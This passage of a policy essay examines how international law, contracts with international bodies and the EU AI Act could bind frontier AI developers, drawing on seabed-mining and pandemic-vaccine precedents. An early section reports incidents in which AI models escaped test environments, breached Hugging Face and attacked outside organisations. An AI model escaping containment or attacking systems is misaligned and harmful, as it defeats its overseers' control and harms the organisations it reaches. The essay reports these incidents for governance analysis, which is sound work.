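The competition rules expressly allow fines for breaking a binding commitment, but the AI Act's list of offences does not name such commitments. The Commission would probably argue that a breach amounts to ignoring a requested measure or to breaking the act itself, though a developer could contest this. A treaty that copies Article 93 should include breach of a binding commitment in its list of offences.

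### The first investigations, and the research exemption

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor their models' use.

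People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, as reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. It also wants to know whether the models breached any organisation based in the EU.

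Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the main legal question of whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The developers have a good argument that it doesn't, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap, because lawmakers had a finished product in mind and the models that escaped were not for sale.

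Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the act may cover models that a company never releases, and notes that, by OpenAI's account, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. The act's preamble gives this argument some support. It exempts a model used purely for internal processes only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Using a model to help build the next commercial model may well be essential to a product.

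The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so a developer that later sells the model may have to answer for how it handled the model before the sale. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". Applying those words to a test that the developer meant to keep in a sealed environment would be a stretch, although a model that has got inside another company's servers is certainly operating in real-world conditions.

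The act's duty to report incidents has the same weakness. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach.

The Commission has a reasonable case, but a court may take years to decide it. A treaty could avoid the argument by attaching its duties to training a model above a certain size instead of to releasing it. By the time a developer is ready to sell a model, it may already have used the model internally for months with weaker safeguards than customers would get.

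### The Security Council and the Lebanon tribunal

States can also direct demands at private bodies without a new treaty. The UN Security Council has made demands of non-state groups such as the Taliban and UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo's independence, the International Court of Justice confirmed that the Council can create obligations for actors other than states, although whether it has done so depends on its intent in each case.

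The UN Security Council could in theory order a developer to stop training a model, but the United States and China host most of the leading developers and can each veto such an order. The order would also depend on a government to enforce it, because under the UN Charter member states, not companies, agree to carry out the Council's decisions.

International courts have very rarely tried a company. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which the UN helped create after the assassination of former prime minister Rafik Hariri, charged two Lebanese media companies with contempt for revealing details about supposed confidential witnesses. Its rules did not clearly cover companies, but in 2014 its appeal judges decided it could try them. The tribunal acquitted the owner of the television channel Al Jadeed, but in 2016 it convicted the publisher of the newspaper *Al Akhbar* and fined the company €6,000.

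The judges relied on a court's power to protect its own proceedings. They did not hold that international criminal law in general applies to companies, so the case would not help a prosecutor who wanted to charge a developer with releasing a dangerous model. If a treaty created an AI tribunal, the tribunal could cite the case against a company that destroyed evidence or intimidated a witness.

### What the current AI treaties and drafts do

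The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the Biden administration signed, takes the usual approach of requiring its parties to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" (quoted in McBride and Thierer, 2025, *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*). Companies have duties under the convention only if those measures create them.

Even a far more drastic proposal leaves the duties with states. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. The drafters acknowledge that they are not well versed in international law. Each state that joined would agree to conduct no training run above 10^24 operations and to "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct one. It would report runs between 10^22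 and 10^24 operations in advance to a new agency, which could monitor them, demand copies of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour. Large groups of AI chips would have to be in facilities that the agency could inspect.

The agency would be powerful, but it would still deal with companies through governments. If it took too long over an application, a developer would have to persuade its government to appeal. If the agency ordered a pause, the developer's duty to obey would depend on national law, so an American developer might raise the objection Montgomery raised about the Outer Space Treaty.

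The drafters could take the text further by adding one sentence after the agency's power to order a pause: "The developer shall comply with the order on receiving it, and national courts shall enforce it." This would show the intention that the court looked for in the Danzig case, but governments might refuse the sentence because it shows that intention.

Some proposals would largely remove private developers from the most dangerous work. Scholefield and colleagues describe several drafts that set a second threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models. One proposal sets this threshold at 10^23 operations and another at 10^24. Their own proposal keeps private developers but gives a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to audit them and pause development. Even under a treaty, someone would have to decide whether a British institute could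 give an order to a company in California.

### What a supranational regime would need

A supranational body is an international institution whose decisions bind companies without a further national law. The EU already has the parts that such a body would need for AI, and MIRI's draft has some of them:

| Task | European Union | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Update the rules | The Commission can change the computing threshold | The agency's head can change thresholds at once where delay is a security risk, but its council must approve within 30 days |
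| Check compliance | The Commission or its experts evaluate models | The agency monitors training runs and inspects chip facilities |
| Give orders | The Commission addresses the company | The agency can order a pause, and states must control companies |
| Hear complaints | The company can go to the Court of Justice | A state can appeal against long delays |
| Enforce | National courts collect the Commission's fines | Each state acts under its own law |

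The last two rows matter most for binding a company. A developer needs a court where it can challenge an order, partly for fairness and partly because national courts will be reluctant to enforce the decisions of a body that nobody can review. The court would have to work quickly. The treaty should also require national courts to enforce the body's decisions without reopening the case. EU law does this for fines, and the national authority checks only that the decision is authentic.

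The body also needs independent funding. MIRI's draft would fund its agency through compulsory contributions from states, on a scale based on the UN's. That would expose it to the kind of funding threat that weakened the UN's list in 2016. A levy on developers, like the one on oil companies, would reduce this problem, provided that no single developer paid so much that the body became reluctant to offend it.

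Membership is harder. The states that matter most are the United States and China, which host the leading developers, and those that supply the chips and chipmaking machines. Taiwan would need a special form of membership because most governments don't recognise it as a state. Voting would also be difficult, because MIRI's draft gives each of the 15 members of the agency's council one vote and lets a majority approve an inspection. Foreign inspectors could therefore visit an American data centre even if the United States had voted against it.

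A small group of allies could agree much sooner than the whole world. Baker favours starting this way because AI is advancing so fast, but he warns that other countries may not accept rules they had no part in making. He suggests that the founders admit any state that accepts the controls, and offer poorer members a share of the benefits. A 1990 American-Soviet accord on chemical weapons included a pledge to work towards a global ban, and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993.

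### Would states ever agree?

States rarely give an international body power over their companies. The best examples come from Europe, where countries had unusual reasons to do it. Euratom's founders had fought one another twelve years before they created it, and they set up a common market, a shared court and a parliamentary assembly at about the same time. Outside Europe, COMESA, a trade bloc of 21 African states, has a competition commission that reviews mergers and can fine companies directly. But neither COMESA nor the original Euratom had a member whose companies dominated the world's most valuable technology.

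Baker notes that the United States and China have traditionally been reluctant to accept limits on their sovereignty or national security. McBride and Thierer think the United States would be foolish to accept any binding limits on AI. They argue that authoritarian states would cheat and catch up, and that no government or company would give inspectors the deep access to models and code that verification requires.

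The point about cheating is serious, and it applies to any AI treaty, including one that binds only states. The point about access is less convincing than it was in January 2025, since American developers now give unreleased models to their own government for review. They have not agreed to show them to foreign inspectors, which would be a much bigger step. Euratom inspected private nuclear plants during the Cold War, but its inspectors' main job was to account for uranium and plutonium, and a ton of uranium is harder for a visitor to take than a trade secret.

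Other governments can bind American developers without waiting for the United States. The AI Act already applies to these developers because they want European customers, and other large markets could adopt the same rules and give a joint body the power to enforce them. A developer that broke the rules could then lose access to several markets at once. This works only while the developer wants those customers. As McBride and Thierer point out, AI companies have already withheld models from Europe because of its regulations, and a developer that kept its most dangerous model for its own use might have no product to withdraw from the market.

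## Why United Nations codes have not bound corporations

The United Nations has been trying to write rules for companies in general since the 1970s. So far, none of these rules lets an international body bill or punish a company, as the narrower treaties on oil spills and nuclear material do.

### Fifteen years on a code of conduct

In 1972 an American newspaper columnist published documents showing that the telephone company ITT had tried to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. Chile took the matter to the UN, where many developing countries already wanted rules for foreign companies that were sometimes richer than their governments. The UN set up a commission and a research centre on transnational corporations, and governments began negotiating a code of conduct in 1977.

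Under the draft code, companies would respect national sovereignty, stay out of local politics, pay no bribes and disclose more about their business. Western governments also wanted the code to cover how governments treat companies, including compensation for nationalised property. Communist governments argued that their own state enterprises should not count as transnational corporations. The negotiators also could not agree on whether the code would be binding, so they put off that decision by writing that companies "should/shall" do things.

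Western governments could wait for a UN code because in 1976 they had adopted voluntary guidelines of their own through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Developing countries could not wait, because after the debt crisis of 1982 they needed foreign investment and began competing for the companies they had wanted to restrain. In July 1992 the negotiators concluded that no consensus was possible, and the UN closed its Centre on Transnational Corporations as a separate body.

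### Reporting to the Global Compact

Secretary-General Kofi Annan tried cooperation instead, launching the Global Compact in July 2000. The political scientist John Ruggie, then one of his advisers, had helped design it. A company joins when its chief executive writes to the Secretary-General endorsing a short list of principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. The company takes on no legal obligation by joining.

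Members' main duty is to publish regular progress reports. For many years, the Compact publicly marked a company that missed its deadline as "non-communicating" and expelled it if another year passed without a report. By January 2011 it had expelled about 2,000 companies, while about 6,000 were taking part. By the mid-2020s it had more than 20,000 corporate members.

A voluntary scheme can enforce a rule against thousands of companies, provided the rule is as simple as a filing deadline. But the Global Compact's staff don't check whether the reports are true or whether the companies behave well. A company with a terrible labour record could therefore remain a member by filing on time, and a decent small firm would be removed if it forgot to file.

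### The Norms that claimed to bind companies

In August 2003 the Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, a group of independent experts that advised the UN's main human rights body, took a much more ambitious approach. It approved draft Norms for transnational corporations and other businesses. The law professor David Weissbrodt had led the drafting. Under the Norms, companies would be obliged to promote, respect and protect human rights within their "spheres of activity and influence". The UN would monitor them, and they would have to compensate people they harmed.

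The International Chamber of Commerce and the International Organisation of Employers campaigned against the Norms, and several Western governments opposed them. In April 2004, before anyone could test the Norms on a company, the governments on the Commission on Human Rights rejected them. The Commission declared that it had not asked for the document, which "as a draft proposal, has no legal standing", and told the experts not to monitor any company under it.

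### Ruggie's case against the Norms

Annan appointed Ruggie in 2005 to recommend what to do next. Ruggie's interim report of 2006 was scathing about the Norms, mainly because their drafters claimed that they both restated existing international law and bound companies directly. Outside a few areas such as war crimes, Ruggie could find no existing law that bound companies directly. The Norms could therefore bind companies more widely only as new law, which no state had agreed to.

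He also thought the Norms divided duties badly between companies and governments. They gave both much the same duties and limited those of companies by their "spheres of influence", a phrase with no settled legal meaning. A mining company has enormous influence in a remote district where the government provides almost nothing, so it might have a duty to run the schools and the police there. The government would then have less reason to provide either, and each could blame the other if neither did.

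Supporters of the Norms had some good replies to these criticisms. They denied that the text relieved governments of their duties, since it left primary responsibility with states. They argued that vague wording was a reason to redraft a document rather than abandon it, and that any proposal for new law lacks legal force at first. They also pointed out that voluntary schemes mostly attract companies that already care about their reputation, and do little about the rest.

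Ruggie was right about the law as it stood, so it was a mistake to claim that companies were already bound. Opponents could easily attack that claim, and supporters did not need it to make their better argument, that states ought to create binding duties for companies.

### The Guiding Principles

Ruggie's own answer was the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council, the Commission's successor, endorsed without a vote in June 2011. They separate the duties of states from the responsibilities of companies, which the Norms had mixed together. A state has a duty under existing international law to protect people from abuse by companies. A company has a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm and dealing with any harm it is involved in. To do this, it should carry out "due diligence", a continuing process of finding risks, acting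 on them and reporting the results. The third part of the text concerns remedies for victims.

Ruggie deliberately called the company's part a "responsibility", which rests on what society expects. The Principles' introduction rules out any reading that creates new obligations under international law. Governments and business groups that had fought the Norms could therefore accept the Principles. Human Rights Watch complained at the time that the Council had endorsed the status quo, in which companies are encouraged but not obliged to respect human rights.

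Some of that encouragement later became law. In 2017 France required its largest companies to carry out due diligence, Germany followed, and the EU adopted a directive in 2024. But national or regional lawmakers can also weaken such laws. The EU has since cut its directive back so far that *A Binding Treaty on Business and Human Rights*, from the Lisbon research centre NOVA BHRE, refers to its "recent demise".

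### Twelve years of treaty talks

In June 2014 Ecuador and South Africa asked the Human Rights Council to begin work on a binding treaty. Twenty members voted in favour, 14 voted against and 13 abstained. The opponents included the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, where many of the world's largest companies are based. China, India and Russia voted in favour, though voting to open negotiations commits a government to very little.

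Many states have stayed away from the negotiations. Only 63, about a third of the UN's members, took part in the eleventh round in October 2025 (Sudhoff 2025, *UN negotiations caught between corporate lobby and the struggle for global justice*). The United States boycotted the early rounds, came in 2021 to argue for a looser agreement, and stopped taking part in the Human Rights Council in 2025 on President Trump's orders. The EU has attended for years without a formal mandate to negotiate. Britain restated its commitment to the Guiding Principles in its statement to the 2025 session (UK Government, *UK Statement for the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations*).

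The treaty would bind companies only indirectly, through national laws, even if every state signed it. In 2017 the chair circulated a paper that listed duties for companies and raised the possibility of an international court to try them. Later drafts have dropped both ideas. Under the 2023 text, which is still the basis for the talks, states that join would have to pass laws that require due diligence and make companies liable for abuses. A committee of experts would review the states' reports but could not judge a company.

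The twelfth session took place in Geneva from 12 to 16 October 2026, a week earlier than first planned (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Binding treaty*). As expected, it did not complete the treaty. The chair had already announced that a revised draft would follow in 2027 (ESCR-Net, *UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights*, 2026). *Un tribunal pour les multinationales* (Huruy, 2026) reports that the idea of an international court for companies came up again during the session and is gaining support in Geneva.

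Negotiations on the treaty seem less advanced than some supporters suggest. The South Centre's *The UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights* (2026), from a think tank of developing countries, describes the eleventh session as the end of most of the technical preparation and the start of the politically decisive phase. But when diplomats met in May 2026 to discuss the preamble and the definitions, only 35 states attended and they were still divided, according to Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations*. Even some campaigners want to slow down. CIDSE (2026), a network of Catholic development charities, asked negotiators to put substance before speed and called the EU's engagement crucial.

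Ruggie thought that business and human rights was too broad a subject for a single treaty because it covers everything from factory safety to privacy. He suggested a much narrower agreement on the worst abuses, but states never tried it.

### What national courts have done meanwhile

People harmed by companies have also asked national courts to enforce international law directly, with their best result in Canada. Three Eritrean refugees sued Nevsun Resources, a Vancouver company with a majority interest in the Bisha gold mine, alleging that Eritrea had conscripted them to work there under brutal conditions. They relied partly on customary international law, which forbids slavery and forced labour. Nevsun asked the courts to dismiss the case before trial.

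In February 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada refused, by five votes to four, to dismiss the international law claims against the company Nevsun. Justice Rosalie Abella wrote for the majority that customary international law is automatically part of Canadian common law, and that it was not "plain and obvious" that companies were exempt from it. The court therefore decided only that the claims were arguable. Nevsun settled later that year on confidential terms, so no court ruled on whether the company had owed or broken a duty under customary international law.

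American courts, by contrast, have restricted suits against corporations for violations of international law. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners bring certain claims for such violations in federal court. Lawyers largely forgot about it until 1980, when an appeals court allowed a torture case under it, and victims' lawyers then began to use it against companies. But in 2013 the Supreme Court excluded conduct outside the United States. In 2018 it barred suits against foreign corporations, and in 2021 it held that general corporate activity in the United States, such as decisions at headquarters, was not enough to connect a case to the country.

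In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al*, members of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, alleged that Cisco had designed and built a surveillance system that helped the Chinese authorities find and torture them. Some of the engineers had worked in California, so the case had a stronger link to the United States than most. On 23 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs. Six of the nine justices agreed that judges may not create any new right to sue for violations of international norms, which closed the remaining route for such claims.

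Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave two reasons. First, such cases nearly always involve foreign policy, since even a suit against an American company usually requires a judge to examine what a foreign government did. Second, the Constitution leaves Congress to decide who may sue. The majority left intact only the three offences that the statute's drafters probably had in mind: piracy, attacks on ambassadors' rights and violations of safe conduct.

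Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that Cisco would have violated universally recognised norms if the allegations were true. The majority did not rule on that question. A company may therefore have broken international law even though its victims cannot bring that claim in an American court. Victims have also lost the bargaining power that these suits gave them. Few suits reached a final judgment, but the US Supreme Court acknowledged that many had produced large settlements.

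One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, in which Congress did create a right to sue. The court rejected that claim as well, because the act does not mention people who help a torturer. Corporations already could not be sued under the act, because the court had held in 2012 that the word "individual" in it covers only human beings.

Given these rulings, an AI treaty meant for the United States to join should state who may sue, name companies as possible defendants, and mention those who help a developer break the rules, such as a cloud provider that hides a training run. It would be better still to put these terms in the act of Congress that carries out the treaty. American judges are unlikely to supply any that are missing. *Cisco* does not affect ordinary claims under state law, such as the class action against OpenAI over the Hugging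 Face breach, but those claims don't enforce international rules.

The plaintiffs in *Nevsun* could rely on a prohibition of slavery that practically every state accepts. No rule of customary international law yet requires a company to test an AI model, so the case would be less useful for AI safety than it seems.

### What a narrow AI agreement could avoid

The UN's efforts suffered a great deal from being too broad, which is the easiest problem to avoid. The Norms applied most of human rights law to every business in the world, whereas an AI agreement could cover perhaps a dozen companies and a few activities, such as training very large models and securing their weights. Governments have acted quickly on narrow subjects before, negotiating the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines in little more than a year, though the United States, Russia and China did not join.

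With so few companies, an inspector could also read every report properly, which the Global Compact can't do. However, each developer would have far more at stake than a typical company did under the Norms, and would probably lobby harder. Drafters should also watch for the kind of bargain that hampered the code of conduct. Developers may ask governments to promise them certain treatment, such as no stricter rules in any country, and negotiators could then spend years on investor protection.

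An AI safety agreement could also avoid the Norms' legal weakness, because developers can sign it and states can openly create a new duty instead of claiming that one already exists.

A duty to "ensure that models are safe" would be as vague as "spheres of influence" and would cause the same dispute over who is responsible for what. It would be better to give the developer and the government separate tasks. For example, the developer might have to give inspectors a model 60 days before using it internally, while the state issues the inspectors' visas and makes sure that nobody obstructs them. But some of the most important duties, such as keeping a model under human control, are hard to put in measurable terms, and a drafter who includes only what is easy to measure could end up with another reporting rule.

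Opposition from home states is at least as serious a problem for AI. In 2014 the governments that voted against a treaty were home to many of the largest companies, but a developing country could still regulate a mine or factory on its own territory. It cannot regulate a model that a company trains in Texas and never sells abroad. If either the United States or China refused to join, about half of the frontier developers could be left outside the agreement. Careful drafting won't solve this, but other governments can still seek a binding promise from the developer itself, which needs no UN vote.

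## Contracts between a company and an international body

Governments could get a binding promise from a developer through a contract between the developer and an international organisation. They would first create the organisation by treaty and give it control over something valuable. The organisation would then offer access to companies that accept its terms. Because each company consents to its duties, this design avoids the legal dispute over the UN's Norms.

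International organisations have used this design for minerals on the deep seabed and for samples of flu viruses.

### Mining the deep seabed

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention (United Nations, 2025) treats minerals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind. No state or company may claim any part of this seabed. The convention created the International Seabed Authority to manage the minerals on everyone's behalf. A company that wants to explore or mine there needs a contract with the Authority, and states parties may not recognise mineral rights obtained any other way.

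A private company can apply only if a state party sponsors it. The company must have that state's nationality, or the state or its nationals must effectively control it. If it is a national of one state party and another controls it, both must sponsor it. The sponsor must also supervise the company. The United States has not joined the convention and so cannot sponsor anyone. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds its contracts through two subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining, which Nauru and Tonga sponsor.

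#### What the company promises

Every applicant must undertake to "accept as enforceable and comply with" its obligations under the convention's mining rules, the Authority's regulations and decisions, and the contract itself. The applicant thus agrees to follow some decisions that the Authority has not yet made. The convention's original text also required miners to share their technology on commercial terms with the Authority's own mining arm. States dropped that duty in 1994, largely to win over the United States and other industrialised countries.

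An exploration contract normally lasts 15 years and can be extended by up to five years at a time. It gives the company the exclusive right to explore for one category of mineral in a defined area. In return, the company must study the environment there, report every year, hand over relevant data and train people from developing countries. The Authority can inspect any installation in the area that the company uses for the work.

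Inspectors and other staff may not disclose trade secrets, even after they leave the Authority. A company harmed by a leak can have the Authority bring the staff member responsible before a tribunal, and the Authority must dismiss that person if the tribunal recommends it. AI developers would probably ask for similar protection before giving foreign evaluators access to an unreleased model.

#### Penalties and suspension

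Under Article 18 of the convention's Annex III, the Authority can impose fines in proportion to the seriousness of a breach. The Authority can suspend or end a contract only if the company has committed "serious, persistent and wilful violations" despite warnings, or has disobeyed a final ruling against it. The Authority must give the company a reasonable chance to go to court before carrying out any of these penalties.

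Emergency orders are an exception. The Authority's Council, which has 36 member states, can order a company to stop or change its operations to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, and the order does not have to wait for a court. Without this exception, a company could keep causing harm until the case ended.

#### A court that companies can use

The convention also created the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a group of 11 judges within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. A private contractor and the Authority can sue each other there. A company that has applied for a contract can challenge a refusal if it has a state sponsor and has met the conditions for applying. The sponsoring state has a right to take part in the case but does not have to bring it.

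Either side can send a dispute about the contract's meaning to commercial arbitration instead. The arbitrators must refer any question about the convention's mining rules to the Chamber, so that they cannot gradually change the treaty's meaning. All states parties must enforce the Chamber's decisions as if their own highest court had made them.

The Chamber can decide whether the Authority exceeded its powers, misused them or broke the contract, but it may not replace the Authority's judgment with its own.

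The tribunal began work in 1996, but nobody brought a contested case to the Chamber until June 2026. The Metals Company had turned to the United States for mining permits, and the Authority's Council had asked for an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. NORI, whose contract was due for renewal in July, sued over an alleged "breach of due process" and asked the judges to stop the Authority from cancelling the contract, according to Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*. Tonga Offshore Mining filed a parallel case.

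NORI filed its application on 5 June, and the Chamber issued a temporary order on 18 July (ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026)). The judges unanimously told the Authority to follow due process in the inquiry and the contract extension, and to clarify its procedures for NORI (Transnational Dispute Management's *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority* (2026)). They did not stop the inquiry (Hong's *Before Exploitation Begins* (2026)). The Authority responded that the orders do not prejudge the merits or the Chamber's jurisdiction (International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber*).

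EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) interprets the orders as treating effective regulation and fair procedure as parts of the same legal order. That seems right, and six weeks is fast for an international court. But it is a little worrying that the first company to appear before the Chamber was suing its regulator. The Authority had been able to sue contractors from the start but had never done so. An AI body with a small legal budget could likewise be sued by a developer with a very large one.

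No one has tested the International Seabed Authority's contract system on commercial mining. The Authority has issued 31 contracts to 21 contractors, all for exploration (Center for Biological Diversity, *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*, 2026). In October 2026 it had still not adopted rules for commercial mining (Mathlouthi, *The plume carries no flag*, 2026). A company that is only surveying the seabed has much less reason to break its contract than one that has paid for a fleet of mining ships.

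### Vaccine doses in return for viruses

Flu vaccine makers need samples of new viruses. A global network of laboratories collects these from patients and shares them through the World Health Organization (WHO). Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing its bird flu samples. It had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine that Indonesians probably could not have afforded. After four years of negotiations, the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

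The framework uses two linked standard contracts. Laboratories inside the network agree to pass pandemic flu samples to an outside organisation only if it has signed a contract with WHO. A manufacturer of vaccines or antiviral drugs that wants samples must then choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces it;
- reserve at least 10% for WHO to buy at affordable prices;
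- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral drugs;
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
- license that technology without royalties, either to those manufacturers or to WHO.

WHO can negotiate the vaccine percentages within a range of 5% to 20%. Makers of other products, such as diagnostic tests, choose one commitment from a separate list, and universities only have to consider contributing. Manufacturers that use the network also pay yearly contributions, which totaled about $28 million a year when the scheme began.

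The percentages apply to vaccine as it leaves the factory. A company that makes four million doses in a week and has promised to donate 8% and reserve 2% must give WHO 320,000 of them and offer it another 80,000 that same week. The timing matters because in the 2009 flu pandemic, rich countries had ordered most of the early vaccine in advance, and donations reached poorer countries late.

By the mid-2020s WHO had signed about fifteen of these contracts with makers of vaccines and antivirals, and dozens more with universities and other laboratories. WHO has estimated that the contracts would provide it with more than 400 million doses in a pandemic. Disputes that the two sides cannot settle by negotiation go to binding arbitration on conditions they both agree to.

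The framework is a set of recommendations to governments, not a treaty, and a government that ignores it breaks no law. The manufacturers' contracts are still binding, because they depend only on the company's signature and WHO's legal capacity to make a contract. A manufacturer doesn't need a state to sponsor it, so WHO can bind one whose government has doubts about the scheme. The Seabed Authority can't bind a miner that has no state sponsor.

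It is unclear how well the promises would hold, because no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011 and no manufacturer has had to give up doses while its own government was demanding them. The contracts cover physical samples but not genetic sequences. A company that can design a vaccine from a sequence in a public database may not need a sample, and advances in vaccine technology are making this easier.

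### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it won't bind any state until enough states ratify it. It would extend the flu framework's approach to other dangerous pathogens and to sequence data.

Participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, each would aim to provide WHO with 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as it produced them. It would donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

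An annex on sharing pathogens and benefits is supposed to settle the details, and states can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts it. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. The Assembly extended it to its next annual meeting or an earlier special session, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and how to set up an advisory group. Delegates told Ramakrishnan, who writes for a group that campaigns for developing countries, that their views were converging. After another round in November, governments repeated that they meant to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic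 Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). If the Assembly adopts the annex then, 60 states would still have to ratify the agreement before it took effect.

The annex also has to settle how much manufacturers can negotiate. Several groups have asked for standard, legally binding contracts in the annex itself (Health Policy Watch's *Critical to complete pandemic agreement by UN meeting in 2026*). A standard contract is quicker to sign and makes it harder for a powerful company to get special terms. The flu framework's menu is more flexible, which probably helped to attract companies with very different products. A menu would be a mistake for AI safety, because a developer that could choose two safety duties out of six would choose the two least demanding, and evaluators can't make up for a missing incident report with an extra test.

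### Why companies sign

Mining companies sign these contracts to secure rights to a piece of seabed, and vaccine makers sign them to get virus samples. Neither has to care much about the common heritage of mankind or about poorer countries. An AI agreement that offered developers only obligations would have to rely on their good intentions or on pressure from their governments.

This inducement weakens when a company can get the same thing elsewhere. The Metals Company turned to the United States as another possible source of mining rights, and vaccine makers can use sequence databases. The states that create an AI body would therefore need to make accepting its terms the only practical way to get what it offers. The duty not to recognise other rights to seabed minerals has this purpose, but it doesn't bind states outside the convention.

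A company's incentive to comply can also weaken after it signs. A vaccine maker gets its virus first and gives up its doses later, when it no longer needs WHO's help and only the contract obliges it to deliver them. An AI developer's incentive could weaken even if its access continues. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in profit from access that the body controls, and expects a 10% chance each year that the body will suspend one of its models, at a cost of $3 billion. The expected cost is $300 million a year, so signing is clearly worthwhile. But when a suspension order arrives, the developer has to compare a certain loss of $3 billion with a loss of $2 billion for each year without access. If it expects the body to readmit it within 18 months, it would save money by disobeying.

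The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem, which is that an inducement large enough to persuade a developer to sign may be too small to make it comply. The international body must also be willing to exclude a developer for a long time.

### What an AI body could offer

No international body controls anything that frontier developers need today. Governments and companies control the most likely candidates:

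| What developers want | Who controls it now | Main weakness as an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Designers such as Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, the machine maker ASML, and governments that license exports | A developer keeps the chips it has already bought |
| Cloud computing | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and some smaller American firms | Some developers own their data centres, and some providers are developers |
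| Access to markets | The EU and national governments | A developer can still use a model internally |
| Government data and contracts | Each government or public agency | The host state is often the most valuable customer |
| A shared safety certificate | Nobody, since none exists yet | It is worth only what buyers, insurers and regulators make it worth |

Chips are the strongest candidate in theory. Baker considers computing power the most workable input for states to control, ahead of data and algorithms, and notes that its supply chain is exceptionally concentrated. He suggests that states could deny chips to countries that break an agreement or stay outside it. The same method could work on companies if the governments of supplier countries licensed large sales only to developers that had signed with the AI body, much as flu laboratories release samples only to signatories.

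But this requires the cooperation of the United States, which has authority over most of the chip designers and most of the customers. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports of chipmaking machines, but they did so largely at American request and with China in mind. Cutting off American developers against Washington's wishes would be very different. Chips also stop working as an inducement once they are delivered, although a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new ones. Baker mentions that future technology may let inspectors monitor how a developer uses individual chips, which would help.

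An advantage of using cloud computing to enforce an agreement is that a provider can withdraw it at any time. This would work well against a developer that rents nearly all its computing, but much less well against Google, which owns data centres and, as a provider, would be enforcing the rules against its competitors.

Other governments could start with market access and their own spending, which they already control. A group of them could agree to buy frontier AI only from developers that had signed, and to accept a shared set of evaluations instead of each requiring its own. A shared certificate would save developers the expense of passing many similar tests. This is the most realistic option without American support, but like the AI Act, it would have little influence over a developer that doesn't need foreign customers.

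The international body's mandate and income should not depend on approving applications, whoever controls access. The Seabed Authority has to develop the seabed's minerals as well as protect the environment, and part of its income would come from mining. An AI body would have the same conflict of interest if it had to promote AI or earned a fee for each model it cleared.

### A model contract in six clauses

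The developer's parent company should sign for the whole group. NORI holds a seabed contract, but a different subsidiary of The Metals Company applied for American permits, so the Authority first had to work out who was responsible for what. The contract should also follow the seabed model on governing law. Seabed contracts are governed by their own terms, the Authority's rules, the convention's mining rules and other compatible international law. No single legislature could then change the developer's duties to the body by amending its contract law.

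#### Covered models

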